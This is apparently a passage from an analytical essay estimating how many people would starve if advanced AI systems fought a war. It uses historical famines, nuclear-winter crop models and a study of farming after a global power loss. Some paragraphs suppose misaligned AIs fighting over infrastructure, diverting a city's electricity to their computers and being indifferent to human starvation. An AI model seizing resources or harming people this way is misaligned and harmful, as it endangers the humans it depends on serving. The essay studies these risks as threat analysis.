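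Sparing people might take very few of an AI's resources, and Redwood Research adds in its notes that keeping them alive in shelters while industry destroyed the biosphere would take fewer than preserving the Earth. But Christiano argues that an AI at war might not be able to give up even a small amount of resources.

Two British decisions in the Second World War fit his argument fairly well. Britain let wheat through its blockade to Greece when a neutral country supplied the ships, but refused to divert ships from its own war effort to Bengal. The cases also differed in that Greece was an ally with sympathisers in Britain and America, while Churchill held Indians in contempt.

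### Speed, precision and electricity

AI systems might fight much faster than human armies. This would save lives only if services also came back quickly, because deaths depend on how long people go without food, water or power. Iraq still had only about a fifth of its pre-war electricity two months after the bombing stopped in 1991.

Large power transformers are often custom-built, and Moersdorf and colleagues report that manufacturers need 12 to 24 months to produce one. A war that lasted a day but destroyed many transformers could leave people without power for a year or more. Advanced AI systems might make repairs faster than human engineers, but they would probably restore their own power first.

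Greater precision would help people who live near a target, such as a family next door to a barracks, more than people who depend on the target, since a bomb that hits a power station exactly still stops the water pumps. Precise weapons could therefore raise the ratio of indirect to direct deaths while total deaths fell.

Like people, AI systems need electricity and factories. Each side would want to defend its own power stations, which might benefit anyone connected to them, but its rival's would be obvious targets. Even an undamaged grid might not serve people, because an AI short of power could divert a city's supply to its computers. Ottoman railways likewise kept running during the famine but gave troops priority over grain.

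One major cause of past famines would disappear. AI systems wouldn't need food or fodder for horses, so they would not have to seize grain, as armies did in Germany in the 1630s and in Persia during the First World War. But people would still starve if the war stopped crops from growing or kept food from reaching them, and researchers have modelled both dangers on a global scale.

### Famine after nuclear war

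In 2022 a team of climate, crop and fishery modellers estimated how many people would starve after a nuclear war, including people in countries that nobody had attacked. Burning cities would send soot into the upper atmosphere, where it would spread worldwide and block sunlight for years. The team ran a climate model with six amounts of soot, then used the resulting temperature, rainfall and sunlight to simulate harvests of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat, along with catches of sea fish.

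They next worked out how many people each country could feed in the second year, after its food stores had run out, assuming that all international food trade had stopped. In the version below, half of the grain now fed to animals goes to people. Each country gives as many people as possible 1,911 calories a day each and gives the rest nothing.

| Soot (million tonnes) | Nuclear weapons used | People killed directly | People without food after two years | People without food per direct death |
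|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 27 million | 255 million | 9 |
| 16 | 250 | 52 million | 926 million | 18 |
| 47 | 500 | 164 million | 2.5 billion | 15 |
| 150 | 4,400 | 360 million | 5.3 billion | 15 |

The 5.3 billion is out of a population of 6.7 billion, because the team used population and food data from 2010. They did not subtract the people killed by the explosions from the number who needed food, so the two counts may overlap. Applying the four-to-one rule to the largest war would give 1.4 billion indirect deaths, about a quarter of the model's figure.

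In the largest war, the weapons hit the United States, Russia, China, Japan, Britain, France and Germany. Nobody attacks India, but its food supply still falls by about 65 per cent. In most countries less than a quarter of the population survives to the end of the second year. Australia is an exception because its wheat does comparatively well.

The outcome depends heavily on assumptions about trade and how people use food. The same team calculated that with 47 million tonnes of soot, there would still be enough food for everyone if countries shared it equally, people ate all the crops now fed to animals, and households wasted nothing. With the same soot and harvests, but no trade and people eating only half of those feed crops, 2.5 billion people would have no food.

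*Food System Adaptation and Maintaining Trade Could Mitigate Global Famine* (Rivers, Hinge et al., 2024) studied the 150-million-tonne case, with and without trade, using a linear optimisation model, which searches for the best use of limited resources. It concluded that the world's population could be fed if trade continued and production of "resilient foods" expanded rapidly. These are foods that can still be produced with little sunlight, such as protein from microbes grown in factories.

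This is good evidence that 5.3 billion deaths would not be inevitable. But an optimisation model gives the best outcome its assumptions allow, and governments after a nuclear war would make mistakes, hoard and quarrel. The blog article *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* notes that researchers still need field trials in simulated nuclear winter conditions.

Scientists also disagree about how much soot would rise high enough to stay in the atmosphere for years. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, traces this disagreement mostly to the scientists' employers. Scientists at universities and civilian agencies have generally found severe cooling, while those at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons have generally doubted it. Ross points out that the laboratories benefit from an aggressive nuclear policy, which is a reason to check their assumptions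 carefully but doesn't show how high the soot would rise.

The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review ordered by the US Congress, did not settle the dispute. Its committee, which ran no models of its own, found that a country would be more likely to use about half of its arsenal than all of it, and that past city fires may be a poor guide to how modern buildings burn. The committee was least certain about the fires and their smoke, and about how ecosystems and people would respond. A United Nations panel expects to publish its own study in 2027.

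The 2022 model leaves out radioactive contamination, stronger ultraviolet light, and shortages of fuel and fertiliser, all of which would increase deaths. It also leaves out most of the ways farmers could adapt, which would reduce deaths.

The model applies to a war between AI systems only if they use nuclear weapons on cities or start similar fires. Ross describes an argument that fear of famine should restrain human governments, because even a successful first strike would ruin the attacker's own harvests, an outcome scientists call "self-assured destruction". That fear would not restrain an AI that had no people to feed, although an AI that relied on solar panels would have its own reason to avoid blocking sunlight.

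### Farming without electricity

Moersdorf and colleagues modelled a disaster closer to what AI systems might cause by fighting over infrastructure, a worldwide loss of electricity. They listed coordinated cyber-attacks and high-altitude nuclear explosions among the possible causes. In their scenario, the weather stays normal, but farms gradually lose industrial supplies.

The researchers divided the world's farmland into small cells and used a regression to relate yields in each cell to fertiliser, pesticides, irrigation and machinery, allowing for climate and soil. They then calculated yields with these inputs reduced. In the first year of their scenario, farmers still have diesel for their tractors and roughly a tenth of the usual fertiliser and pesticides, but electric irrigation pumps stop. From the second year they have no fuel, artificial fertiliser or pesticides, and rely on draught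 cattle and manure.

| Crop | Fall in yield, first year | Fall in yield, second year |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |
| Maize | 30% | 48% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |

Losses reach 75 per cent in parts of Europe and other regions with highly industrial farming. Africa loses about 26 per cent on average, because many of its farmers already use few industrial inputs. This reverses the usual wartime pattern, in which poor countries' food supplies fail first, although poor countries that import grain would still suffer when exporters ran short.

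The real losses could well be larger. The model leaves out whether farmers know how to work without machines. It also leaves out the supply of seed, and many modern varieties grow well only with plenty of fertiliser. An earlier estimate, based on yields before industrial farming, put the loss at 60 per cent. The regression fits the data only moderately well and predicts low yields poorly. It also implies that rice would grow better without pesticides, which the researchers found surprising.

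A deeper problem is that the regression compares different farms at one time. A farm that has always used little fertiliser has suitable seed, tools and skills, while one that suddenly loses its fertiliser may have none of these. But people would adapt. A commentator quoted in *Just how secure is the global food supply?* (Advanced Science News) stressed that farm households respond to economic incentives, which the regression does not include.

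Moersdorf and colleagues estimated yields but not deaths. A loss of 35 to 48 per cent is close to the fall in crop calories in the nuclear scenario with 47 million tonnes of soot. In that scenario, either everyone could eat or 2.5 billion people could have no food, depending on sharing and trade. The comparison is rough, because cold hits northern exporters hardest while a power failure spreads the losses more evenly. In simulations of the food trade, most countries lost a quarter to a half of their food imports after such an infrastructure failure, compared with at least half after a nuclear war with a similar effect on yields.

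Moersdorf and colleagues also assumed that some transport would keep working, so that food could still reach people. In past wars, transport often failed to deliver food. People in Tonkin, for example, starved while southern Vietnam had rice to spare.

Each of these studies isolates one kind of damage. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) goes furthest and supposes that the United States loses all its crops and foreign trade while its infrastructure stays intact. It acknowledges that an armed conflict would also kill people and damage infrastructure. Factories that make protein from microbes need power and equipment, so if a war darkened the sky and also cut off electricity, using them to replace the lost food would depend on restoring power.

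### Neutral, colonised and occupied peoples

People have fought every war so far, but all of humanity might be bystanders to a war between AI systems. In past wars, soldiers and villagers ate the same grain and caught the same diseases, so even a commander indifferent to civilian deaths had some reason to avoid an epidemic. A starving population could also hide food, desert or rebel.

Neutral peoples, such as the Persians in the First World War, are the closest precedent for humans caught in a war between AI systems. Persia's government was too weak to keep foreign armies out, much as human governments might be too weak to restrain advanced AI systems. But the armies in Persia competed with villagers for food and pack animals, while AI systems would compete with humans for electricity, land and materials.

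Colonised peoples are a less exact match, because their rulers were at war and used their labour. Bengal's factories supplied the Allies, so British generals could argue for famine relief on military grounds. An AI that did not use human labour would not have that reason to send food. Bengal also had officials who cared about the famine's victims, including the viceroy, Lord Wavell. Greenblatt guesses that misaligned AIs would probably have at least a small motive to keep people alive, which is in effect a guess that someone in power would care, as Wavell did.

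Occupied peoples are also an imperfect parallel to bystanders in a war between AI systems, because occupiers often wanted something from them and sometimes wanted them dead. The Japanese took rice and labour from Java, and German policy in Ukraine was partly to starve people. The people of Tonkin are a closer parallel, but only in relation to the Americans, who bombed Tonkin's railway but did not occupy it.

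The historical pattern carries over least well where deaths depended on decisions. We can't tell from the historical record whether an AI would let a grain ship pass, or how soon it would repair a pump that only people used. Human belligerents acted from hatred and greed as well as pity, and an AI might have none of these motives. The pattern carries over much better for the physical effects of war, since sewage in a water main causes typhoid whether a human or an AI chose to bomb the pumping station.

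The closest parallels have some of the worst data. If Persia had 11 million people in 1914, a toll of 500,000 would be about 5 per cent of its population and a toll of 2 million about 18 per cent. Both tolls include an unknown number of influenza deaths. The same shares of today's world population would be roughly 370 million and 1.5 billion people.
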